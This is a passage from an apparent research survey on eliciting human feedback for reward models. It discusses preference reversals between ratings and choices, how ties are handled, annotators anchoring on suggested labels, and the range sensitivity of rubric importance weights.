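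Even an outright reversal in the table may not mean that anyone contradicted themselves, because the ratings and choices may have come from different people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* that the same annotators gave both, but an appendix by Bansal and colleagues describes 26 annotators, of whom 13 gave ratings and 13 made choices. The people who gave ratings may, for example, have cared more about completeness and less about brevity than those who made choices.

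Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out random error because the same people answered twice and their reversals nearly all went in the same direction. The split between 7.8 and 6.4 per cent in the table isn't evidence of a systematic effect, since it only reflects which response happened to be number 1. To find such an effect, you would have to sort the pairs by some feature, such as which response was longer, and see whether choices favoured it more than ratings did. Bansal and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and that length hardly varied with the rating. But the responses were all short, so we can't infer much from this about the long ones that chatbots often produce now.

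The reversals also tended to involve pairs with closer ratings. The ratings of the two responses differed by 1.28 points on average when the two methods picked opposite winners, compared with 1.58 when they picked the same one. One annotator's rating of a response typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, so many of the reversals may involve differences too small for a few raters to measure reliably. By contrast, the students who reversed their preferences between bets had said those preferences were fairly strong.

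Some of the annotators' explanations suggest that people judge responses differently when they rate them than when they choose between them. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named two people only once each. Both responses broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the longer one, and one of the two called the shorter response "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the longer response alone listed the rules it had broken and gave it 2, 1 and 2, while the shorter one got 4, 4 and 5. This fits Hsee's theory, because a broken rule is visible in a single response, while dullness is easier to notice beside something livelier. But the abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which people rated dense responses higher but favored accuracy when choosing, and a few examples can't establish which tendency is more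 common.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a design close to Hsee's. Annotators rated both responses in a pair side by side, again from 1 to 7. The resulting order disagreed with the order from the separate ratings in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. That may be right, but they didn't report how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

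### Later comparisons

Zhao and colleagues had the same people use both methods, though to judge paintings instead of text. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, rated 150 works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed better when derived from their choices than from their ratings (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 means identical rankings). Each expert rated a painting once on each quality but compared it with about 24 others, and the extra judgments alone would make the choice-based rankings more stable. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the choice-based rankings still agreed better when they equalised the number of judgments. Agreement between experts doesn't show how often an expert's ratings contradict their own choices.

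In the study of legal work described earlier, Yang and colleagues collected both choices and rubric scores from the same pool of lawyers. To avoid treating either method as the correct one, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three versions of each document, with prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for their rubric scores, only slightly better than guessing. When Yang and colleagues combined the judgments on each task, the correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores.

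This is the best evidence in favour of choices, but the alternative was a rubric, which was more restrictive than an overall rating. The rubrics awarded points for particular elements and deducted them for faults such as invented facts, so a lawyer couldn't reward a strength that the rubric's author hadn't listed. The prompts may also have changed a document's general polish more than the listed elements. A lawyer giving each document a single mark out of seven might have done much better than the rubric.

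*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides data for a fairer comparison. Its 31,250 judgments of responses to open-ended prompts include both choices and ratings from 1 to 5, with 25 ratings for each response. A researcher could split the raters into two panels, measure how often the panels disagree about which response is better, and check whether raters and choosers disagree more often than the two panels do.

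Testing whether individuals contradict themselves requires the same person to both rate and choose. In the evaluations described in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, annotators score two responses from 1 to 5 and then say which they prefer. But someone who has just given a 4 and a 3 will probably prefer the 4, if only to be consistent, so this arrangement is likely to hide reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic's design would work better. Annotators would rate each response on its own, return later to choose between them, and repeat some of each task to measure random error. The repeats are essential. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who made the same 75 comparisons in two sessions preferred the same response both times in only 68 per cent of cases. With that much inconsistency, a 34 per cent reversal rate between ratings and choices wouldn't be surprising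 even if the method had no effect.

### When annotators see no difference

Ties were the largest source of disagreement in the table, yet many labelling jobs don't allow them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observes that annotator guidelines usually ruled out ties, and that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed at the time. People often declare ties when they can. Annotators in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) marked 39 of 96 comparisons as equally good. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, ties are most common when the models are closely matched. For those pairs, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1 per cent.

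Without a tie button, people who find two responses equally good have to pick one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that they pick at random, and shows in a mathematical model that the reward model's estimates of preference strength are then wrong. Experiments by Erlandsson and colleagues give reason to doubt the assumption. Participants read about two medical projects and stated, for example, how many male patients one project would have to save to be as attractive as another that saved 100 female patients. Between 88 and 95 per cent gave answers that valued men and women equally. When they later had to choose between the projects they had matched, over 80 per cent chose to save the women. Participants also tended to choose children over adults and compatriots over foreigners after matching the projects.

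This could reflect a real preference that people were reluctant to put into numbers, or a slight consideration that decided the choice only because they had to pick one. The distinction matters for a reward model because, under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80 to 20 split implies a substantial score difference of about 1.4, however slight the consideration behind it.

Suppose that 100 annotators compare responses A and B. Of these, 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 see no difference. The score difference in favour of A depends on what happens to the 40:

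| Treatment of the 40 ties | A against B | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators must choose, and do so at random | 65 to 35 | 0.62 |
| The developer discards the ties | 45 to 15 | 1.10 |
| Annotators must choose, and all take B because it is longer | 45 to 55 | −0.20 |

In the last case, the reward model ranks B above A, although three times as many people preferred A. Discarding ties avoids this but exaggerates the lead, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found with the Chatbot Arena data. Developers often discard ties anyway because common training methods need a winner. Bansal and colleagues dropped the "equal" choices before training on comparisons, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) filters out pairs that its annotator model predicts will be ties. The Command A evaluations count a tie as half a win for each side, which on average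 gives the same result as breaking ties at random.

A tie button has a disadvantage too, since annotators can use it to avoid comparing two long responses. That may be why Bansal and colleagues asked people to use theirs sparingly. A developer could measure the effect of forcing a choice by giving the button to a random half of the annotators. Forcing a choice would add only noise if the extra choices made by the other half divided evenly between longer and shorter responses, but it would also add bias if they favoured the longer ones.

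### Which question resembles the use?

The evidence doesn't show whether ratings or choices are the correct method, so a developer might reasonably prefer the one that more closely matches how the model will be used. Choices suit a company that has to decide which of two models to release, or that picks the best of several responses before showing one to the user. But they don't show whether the better response is good enough. If both responses to a medical question are dangerous, an annotator can still choose the less dangerous one. A developer who needs to know whether to send that response would do better with a rating against a fixed standard. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about paintings, and combine the two methods by using choices to determine the order and ratings to set the scale.

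Most people who use a chatbot see a single response, which favours ratings if the aim is to predict how satisfied users will be. But what people notice when they read a response is not always what matters to them later. A student who buys Hsee's smaller dictionary will still find words missing, even with no other dictionary to compare it with. Similarly, a tenant who asks how to contest an eviction may be delighted with a clear, sympathetic response that omits the filing deadline. An annotator who rates this response alone may be delighted too, but one who sees it beside a response that includes the deadline is more likely to notice the omission.

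Side-by-side comparison can also draw attention to differences that would never matter to a user, such as slightly neater formatting. Developers therefore need some evidence from actual use, such as whether the tenant filed in time. Using the same kind of question that produced the training labels to compare finished models is a poor substitute, because Bansal and colleagues found that this tends to favour the model trained on answers to that kind of question.

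## Are annotators anchored by suggestions and earlier items?

People tend to start from whatever number or label is in front of them and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Two people can therefore disagree when answering the same question in the same form because they started from different values. In an early example, Lichtenstein and Slovic explained high selling prices by proposing that people start from the amount they could win.

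### A search that starts high or low

Health economists use a method called the time trade-off to measure how bad people think an illness is. *Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) used a version in which people compare two lives. Life A lasts 10 to 20 years, all in full health. Life B is ten years in full health followed by ten years with the illness. If the respondent prefers Life A, the computer shortens it by a year, and if they prefer Life B, the computer lengthens Life A by a year. Near the end, the steps are half a year. The search stops when the two lives seem equally good, and the utility of the illness is then the length of Life A in years minus 10, divided by 10.

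Suppose two people have the same vague opinion of an illness. The first starts with a Life A of 20 years, which is shortened one year at a time. They prefer Life A until it reaches 16 years, where they are indifferent, so the utility is 0.6. The second starts with a Life A of 10 years, which is lengthened one year at a time. They prefer Life B until Life A reaches 14 years, where they are indifferent, so the utility is 0.4. Both would have accepted anything from 14 to 16 years as the point of indifference, but each stopped at the first acceptable value they reached.

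Augestad and colleagues randomly assigned 484 people to eleven starting lengths and asked each to value eight illnesses. Moving from the shortest start to the longest raised the average utility by 0.37, or by 0.19 after the researchers excluded people who seemed to have misunderstood the task. The exclusions removed 28 per cent of the people who started at 10 years but only 4 per cent of those who started at 20, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may have been anchoring, and 0.19 may be too low. Impatience explains little of the effect, which fell by only about 0.03 when the researchers left out answers from people who declared the lives equal on the first screen.

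The ranking of the illnesses hardly changed, because the starting point moved all eight by similar amounts. An anchor that raises every rating equally would not harm a reward model that uses only differences between scores, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether a response is good enough to send. An anchor that favours one of two responses could bias the choice between them.

### Anchors on a labelling screen

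Chapman and Johnson suggest that an anchor brings to mind the features it shares with the thing being judged and makes the differences harder to think of. If so, an anchor doesn't have to be a number, and a labelling interface contains several possible anchors.

| Possible anchor | How it could influence the label |
|---|---|
| A pre-filled or AI-suggested label | The annotator looks for reasons to agree and accepts anything plausible |
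| The first response read | It becomes the standard for judging the second |
| Earlier items in the batch | An average response looks good after several bad ones |
| The scale's labels and midpoint | Undecided annotators stay near the middle |
| Worked examples in the guidelines | A response gets a high rating because it resembles the example of a good one |

Earlier items could also have the opposite effect to the one in the table. A run of bad responses might make the next one look better (a contrast effect) or worse (assimilation, which is closer to anchoring in the usual sense). Most of the experiments concern suggested labels.

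### Suggestions from a model

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt mentioned. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as a list under the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

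The crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent when annotators hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions, and by 81 to 87 per cent when they had. The overlap stayed in that range even when annotators were told the suggestions came from an AI. Annotators found one theme, that people based their decision on data, in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured accuracy. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

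GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked, so these results don't prove that its suggestions made the labels worse. Separating help from anchoring requires two equally good sources of suggestions that often disagree. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had already reported such an experiment with parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of sentences. The annotators were five students with about seven months of training and practice. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected another student's analysis, and two more each corrected the output of a different parser. None of them knew where the analysis came from.

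The Turbo and RBG parsers both scored 82 per cent against the labels that began with a student's analysis. Against the labels that began with Turbo's output, Turbo scored 89 per cent and RBG 85. Against those that began with RBG's output, RBG scored 88 per cent and Turbo 84. Each parser therefore looked better than the other when the labels began with its own output.

Berzak and colleagues also found that anchoring made the labels worse. Where the versions differed, a fifth student, who didn't know the sources, preferred the label that came from a human in 57 to 64 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 to 85 per cent when a reviewer had accepted a suggestion that only one parser had made, and 52 to 58 per cent when both parsers had made the same suggestion. So most of the loss in quality came from suggestions specific to one parser.

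Suggestions can anchor experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned topics to interview transcripts, each working on one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 44 per cent without suggestions and 72 per cent with them. Four people is a small sample, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript.

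People are also more likely to agree with an AI's suggestion when disagreeing takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they said no. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy didn't fall with this mix of right and wrong suggestions. A developer who asks annotators to explain only their disagreements with an AI judge would create the same incentive to agree.

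### Studies that found little bias

Beck, Eckman and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This made no difference to how people treated the next seven.

Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, studied nine experts who marked the steps of reasoning in students' diagnoses. Experts who saw suggestions agreed with the model that produced them slightly more than experts who didn't, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted only a little over half of the suggestions. Experts with suggestions agreed with experts without them about as well as experts without suggestions agreed with each other, and Schulz and colleagues judged the bias negligible. Perhaps the experts resisted the suggestions because they had already done the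 task unaided, and because the interface showed suggestions in grey and didn't count them until someone accepted them. However, among the experts who labelled medical texts, the higher agreement with the model continued in a round without suggestions.

The result most favourable to suggestions comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Students sorted tweets by their attitude to government measures, and the researchers checked 60 of each student's answers against expert labels. Students without suggestions were right 71 per cent of the time, and those given suggestions by a fixed model were right 91 per cent of the time. The second group rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions throughout, so they weren't accepting them blindly. But the 60 tweets came from the set used to train the model, and its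 suggestions for them were right 97 per cent of the time. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68 per cent of the time. The improvement may therefore have been much smaller on new tweets.

### What about preference comparisons?

Most of these studies asked annotators to sort texts into categories, and it isn't clear how well the results carry over to comparisons between responses. A suggestion that response A is better might influence annotators less, because they can see both responses, or more, because there is often no fact that would show the suggestion is bad. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), irrelevant anchors shifted doctors' estimates of risk but seemed to matter less for the treatments they chose, which gives some reason to hope that choices are more robust.

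Direct evidence is scarce. Kaufmann and colleagues describe question order and anchoring on earlier items as challenges for preference elicitation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls distortion from the conditions of annotation plausible and testable, but does not claim that anyone has measured it.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons for training reward models, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. Without ties, that would be a split of about 52.5 to 47.5, or a score difference of 0.10 under the Bradley-Terry model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that annotators may remember the later response better, or that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses. Assigning positions at random would have ruled out the second explanation. A reading study described in a later section found no position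 bias.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used a better design, in which people compared pairs of responses and then the same pairs with the two responses swapped. Someone who guesses will pick the same side both times in about half of the pairs, so these same-side choices show a position bias only if clearly more of them favor one side than the other.

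For earlier items, the evidence is mostly anecdotal or comes from other tasks. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row, which is a contrast effect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a pattern that looks more like assimilation. As three annotators worked through successive batches, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. The paper attributes this to fatigue, but the runs would also grow if one label simply became more common. Even the division of questions between screens can matter, since *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites work in which it changed how many tweets people labelled as hate speech. (A later section considers whether trained models pick up such differences.)

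### Remedies in a labelling interface

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list three remedies: avoid anchors, provide several opposed anchors, and use different experts who have different anchors.

The surest protection against anchoring by suggested labels is to show no suggestion until the annotator has answered. The form starts blank, a slider has no handle until the annotator clicks on it, and any AI opinion stays hidden. This may not slow annotators down, since Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions didn't save their crowdworkers any time. But Choi and colleagues' experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, so hiding them could add a lot of time when the texts are long. Some anchors are unavoidable, because people have to read one response first and guidelines usually need examples. Warning annotators that someone will check their work probably won't help much with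 these, as Brewer and colleagues found that accountability didn't reduce anchoring in doctors' judgments.

An interface could provide opposed anchors by showing an argument for each response, and the guidelines could do so by including both a short and a long example of a good response. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people when the model was wrong. Showing two outputs with contrasting judgments seemed to reduce this over-reliance. The results were less encouraging in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where people saw a model's two candidate answers to difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong could have been due to chance. Two candidates may both be wrong, but this is less of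 a problem when annotators choose between two responses, because the arguments cover every answer except a tie.

The first anchor may also keep influencing answers after an opposing one appears. Augestad and colleagues tested an older search procedure that began with an offer of zero healthy years and then usually jumped to five. Starting at five instead raised the average utility by 0.09, even after exclusions. They caution that the offer of zero years, which means immediate death, may have affected people for reasons other than anchoring.

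Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that a related remedy, asking people for reasons against the anchor, is effective. Before an annotator accepts a suggestion that A is better, the interface could ask for one way in which B is better. This takes time, but it doesn't require an analyst to be present.

Giving different people different anchors is the easiest remedy to automate. Software can randomise which response appears first, the order of the items and a slider's starting position. It can also show different annotators suggestions from different models, and record what each person saw.

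### What randomising does to the labels

Suppose a response is scored half a point too high when it follows a poor one and half a point too low when it follows a good one. If all annotators see the items in the same order, averaging their scores can't remove this bias. If each annotator sees a different random order, the errors cancel out in the average, provided that good and poor responses are equally likely to come just before the one being scored.

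Each rating is still off by half a point. If ratings already vary by about one point for other reasons, the extra error raises that to √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 points. The developer would then need about 25 per cent more ratings to make the average as precise as before.

Choices behave in much the same way. Suppose A is better than B by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and appearing on the left adds half a point. Annotators will choose A 82 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 62 per cent when it is on the right. The average is 72 per cent, close to the 73 per cent expected without the bias. But most labelling jobs collect only one judgment per pair, so the developer cannot average the two orders and has to hope that the errors cancel out across the thousands of other pairs on which the reward model trains.

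Randomising works less well when the anchors lie mostly on one side of the answer. Augestad and colleagues point out that almost any starting point is too low for a very mild illness and too high for a very severe one. If people's answers move a fifth of the way towards starting points that average 0.5, a utility of 0.9 becomes 0.82 on average and a utility of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64. Random slider positions could likewise make excellent and terrible responses look more alike than annotators think they are.

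Annotators may also change their standards over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One of them marked 5.6 per cent of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, on a different day. Because the items were in random order, the change affected every group of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the overall rate.

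Randomizing the order of items doesn't help with anchoring on an AI suggestion that every annotator sees, because the suggestion is the same wherever the item appears. The developer would have to vary the suggestion or withhold it from a random share of annotators. Comparing labels made with and without the suggestion would at least show how far it had shifted them.

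## Do importance weights reflect how much each criterion varies?

Many labelling jobs ask for separate scores on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness and style. Someone then has to decide how much each criterion counts towards the total, and the obvious way is to ask how important it is. Decision analysts distrust this question because the right weight depends on how much the criterion can vary, and people tend to ignore that when they judge importance. Analysts call this bias range insensitivity.

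### What a weight means

In the additive value model, which the food experts used in their workshop, an option's total value is

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on criterion i, and vᵢ converts that level to a scale from 0 (the worst level in the range) to 1 (the best). The weights wᵢ add up to 1. If an option moves from worst to best on criterion i and nothing else changes, vᵢ rises by 1 and V rises by wᵢ. The weight is therefore the value of that change, called a swing, relative to the swings on the other criteria. This means a weight of 0.6 for accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing which levels of accuracy count as 0 and 1.

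Suppose a developer judges responses on accuracy, which ranges from 60 to 100 per cent of claims correct, and on tone, which ranges from 1 to 5. Accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and tone 0.4, and value rises linearly on both criteria. The developer then considers only responses that are at least 80 per cent correct, which halves the range of accuracy. Going from the lowest to the highest accuracy is now worth half as much, so the weight on accuracy has to fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Dividing both weights by their new total of 0.7, so that they add up to 1 again, gives 0.43 for accuracy and 0.57 for tone.

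Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, derive the general rule for adjusting a criterion's weight when its range changes. If the new range is worth T times as much as the old one, the analyst multiplies the weight by T and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

The table shows what happens to two responses if the developer forgets to do this.

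| | Response A (95% correct, tone 2) | Response B (85% correct, tone 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original range, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| Shorter range, weights still 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Shorter range, weights 0.43 and 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

With the old weights, A overtakes B, although neither the responses nor the developer's preferences have changed.

### Do people adjust their weights?

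Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 20 students weight six criteria for choosing a flat and six for siting a gas plant, with instructions to take ranges into account. The students gave the least important criterion 10 points and the others multiples of that. The students then repeated both tasks with a different range for one criterion. For example, the flats had 0 to 20 break-ins a year in one version and 0 to 15 in the other. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, which is no better than guessing, and one was exactly right.

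Most of the required changes were small, typically 5 to 15 per cent of the original weight, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some sensitivity to range. The second, much simpler experiment described three cars that did 10, 20 and 30 miles to the gallon and differed in how heavy they were. The experimenter's weights were 0.667 for mileage and 0.333 for heaviness. Students then had to imagine that every car's mileage had doubled, which should raise the ratio of the weights from 2:1 to 4:1 (0.8 and 0.2). Of the 34 students who were free to say that nothing should change, 24 said that, and only five gave the right answer. A second group, told that the weights ought to change, did no better, though Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that the wording confused them.

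Later researchers measured the bias with an index that is 0 if people leave a weight unchanged when a criterion's range changes and 1 if they adjust it fully. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted too little, though the bias was smaller when weights were estimated by regression than when people were asked for ratios directly. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives that study's index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

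One possible explanation is that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise their answer when the options in front of them are more alike. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron that fit this idea. Range affected the weights in only one of them, which used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that people couldn't relate to anything they knew. An annotator's five-point scale for helpfulness may be more like those scales than like a familiar one such as miles per gallon, so annotators might be more sensitive to range than the other five experiments suggest.

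### Swing weighting and trade-off questions

Swing weighting replaces the question about importance with one about a specific improvement. For the accuracy and tone example, it goes like this:

1. The analyst states the worst and best levels of each criterion: 60 and 100 per cent of claims correct, and a tone of 1 and 5.
2. The person imagines a response with the worst level on both, and says which criterion they would raise to its best level first. They pick accuracy, and that swing gets 100 points.
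3. They say how much the other swing is worth in comparison, e.g. 67 points for tone.
4. The analyst divides by the total, which gives 100/167 = 0.6 and 67/167 = 0.4.

When accuracy ranges only from 80 to 100 per cent, the same person should choose tone first, giving it 100 points and accuracy 75. The weights are then 0.57 for tone and 0.43 for accuracy.

In a trade-off question, the person compares two responses instead of assigning points. The analyst describes one with perfect accuracy and the worst tone, and another with lower accuracy and the best tone, then varies the lower accuracy until the person finds the two equally good. Suppose this happens at 73.3 per cent. The person would then give up 26.7 percentage points of accuracy for the full four-point range of tone. This rate of trade-off doesn't depend on the range of accuracy, so the analyst can use it to calculate weights for any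 range. A 40-point range of accuracy is worth 40/26.7, or 1.5 times, the full range of tone, which gives weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for tone. A 20-point range is worth 0.75 times the full range of tone, which gives weights of 0.43 and 0.57. But such questions are hard to answer. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe them as sometimes complex, often difficult to understand and seldom realistic.

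Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared the methods in two experiments. The table shows the index for each method, as Monat reports it. The last column applies it to the example above, treating the index as the share of the required change that people make.

| Method | Index | Weight for accuracy after its range halves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about importance | 0.12 | 0.58 |
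| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.49 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.43 |

Both remedies greatly reduced the bias, but neither removed it. Trade-off questions also introduced a different bias by giving the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did. This may be why Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several procedures and checking their results against each other.

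Monat gives an example in which partly adjusting the weights isn't enough to change the winner. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When prices are rescaled to this range, the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0. The most expensive car is better in every other respect. With unadjusted weights, the cheapest car wins by 7.0 to 3.0. With fully adjusted weights, it loses by 1.8 to 8.2. But if the weights move only about as far as they did with swing weighting in Fischer's experiments, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

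Monat therefore prefers to fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the buyer can imagine, then use ordinary importance weights. A $200 price difference would then be a small step on a long scale. This method is attractive for labelling because it requires no special questions once the scale exists. But it relies on people having the same range in mind when they give the weights, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

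### Scores that developers add together

Suppose annotators score correctness and style from 1 to 5, and the developer adds the scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. These weights represent the relative value of raising each score from 1 to 5. If the guidelines define a style score of 1 as unreadable, but whoever chose the weights was thinking of the difference between clumsy and elegant prose, style will get too little weight.

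Rescaling can cause the opposite problem. As models improve, the responses to a prompt may all score between 4.6 and 4.8 for correctness but vary widely in style. If the developer rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 over the current responses, the 0.2-point difference in correctness spans the whole scale, as the $200 did for the cars, and gets a weight of 0.7. Leaving the scores on their original scale avoids this.

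*MatrixReward* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, stretches each criterion in this way when it calculates weights from the current responses. It gives more weight to criteria whose stretched results are more spread out and overlap less with the others. Because stretching discards the size of the original range, a criterion on which the responses are nearly equal can still get a high weight. It also combines these weights with separate importance weights, on the grounds that variation doesn't show how much a criterion matters.

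### Where rubric weights come from

The problem is weaker when a criterion is either met or unmet. A rubric for a medical question might award 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance. With only two levels, the swing is fixed, and the 8 points are its value. A doctor judging how important the advice is will probably think about the same difference, between a response that includes it and one that doesn't. But "unmet" can still cover a range of failures. A response that fails "contains no factual errors" loses the same number of points whether it got a date wrong or recommended a lethal dose.

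HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is the best-known rubric set of this kind. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 for each. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the sum of the points for the criteria that are met, divided by the total of the positive points. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5, 5 and −8, a response that meets the first two gets 15/20, or 0.75. If it also makes the mistake described in the last criterion, it gets 7/20, or 0.35. (Whether 0.75 on one prompt is worth as much as 0.75 on another is a matter for the next section.)

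*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for not clearly explaining why some criteria get more points than others. Other rubric sets explicitly ask for points based on importance. For example, *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark, tells its rubric designers to assign each criterion up to 10 points according to its importance.

The rubrics used in training are often weighted without a person judging each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one. The researchers then chose a number for each label: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". Summing the criteria with these fixed weights could be brittle, and results were better overall when an AI judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from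 1 to 10. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge generated for each task with one fixed set chosen by the researchers. The two performed similarly, but the fixed set did slightly better.

During training, *MetaRubric* (2026) and *Focal Reward* (2026) shift weight towards criteria that the model still fails. In the additive model, a criterion that every response meets adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect which response ranks higher. Reducing its weight does no harm as long as every response continues to meet it. Raising the weight of a criterion that some responses fail, however, changes how much the model should give up on other criteria to meet it. *MetaRubric* limits the changes for this reason, so that they shift the emphasis of training without changing the rubric's priorities.

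### Has anyone tested the weights?

No one appears to have repeated Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's experiment with AI feedback, though it would be easy to do. Annotators would see a set of responses that varies either widely or only a little in accuracy, then weight the criteria either by judging importance or by swing weighting. If accuracy received the same weight in both sets, annotators would be insensitive to range too.

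The closest test concerns AI judges that score each criterion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet it and those that don't. If the gap is 30 for one criterion and 15 for another, equal weights make the first count twice as much. One judge's gaps averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so gaps of this size are ordinary. The formula resembles the range rule, but here the gap depends on how confident the judge is rather than on what people value.

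Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling every gap to the same size. With one judge, the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies its random error. Reducing each score to yes or no lowered the share to 31.4 per cent because it produced many ties.

Fan and colleagues also found that the benchmark's official importance weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. This is weak evidence about whether the official weights are right, because the study defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response met, which treats all criteria as equally important. Weights that reflected real differences in importance would probably do badly against that standard.

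Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, used a better standard, the labels in six benchmarks that record which of two responses was preferred. They kept the rubrics and the verdicts on each criterion the same and changed only the weights. Equal weights gave the same preference as the labels 73.0 per cent of the time on average, and weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly did so 73.2 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to about 75.7 per cent when GPT-4.1 judged which criterion in each pair was more important and reconsidered its answers if they were inconsistent. The researchers chose two of this method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have raised its agreement a little. None of the weights came from people, so the result doesn't show how well people would assign them.

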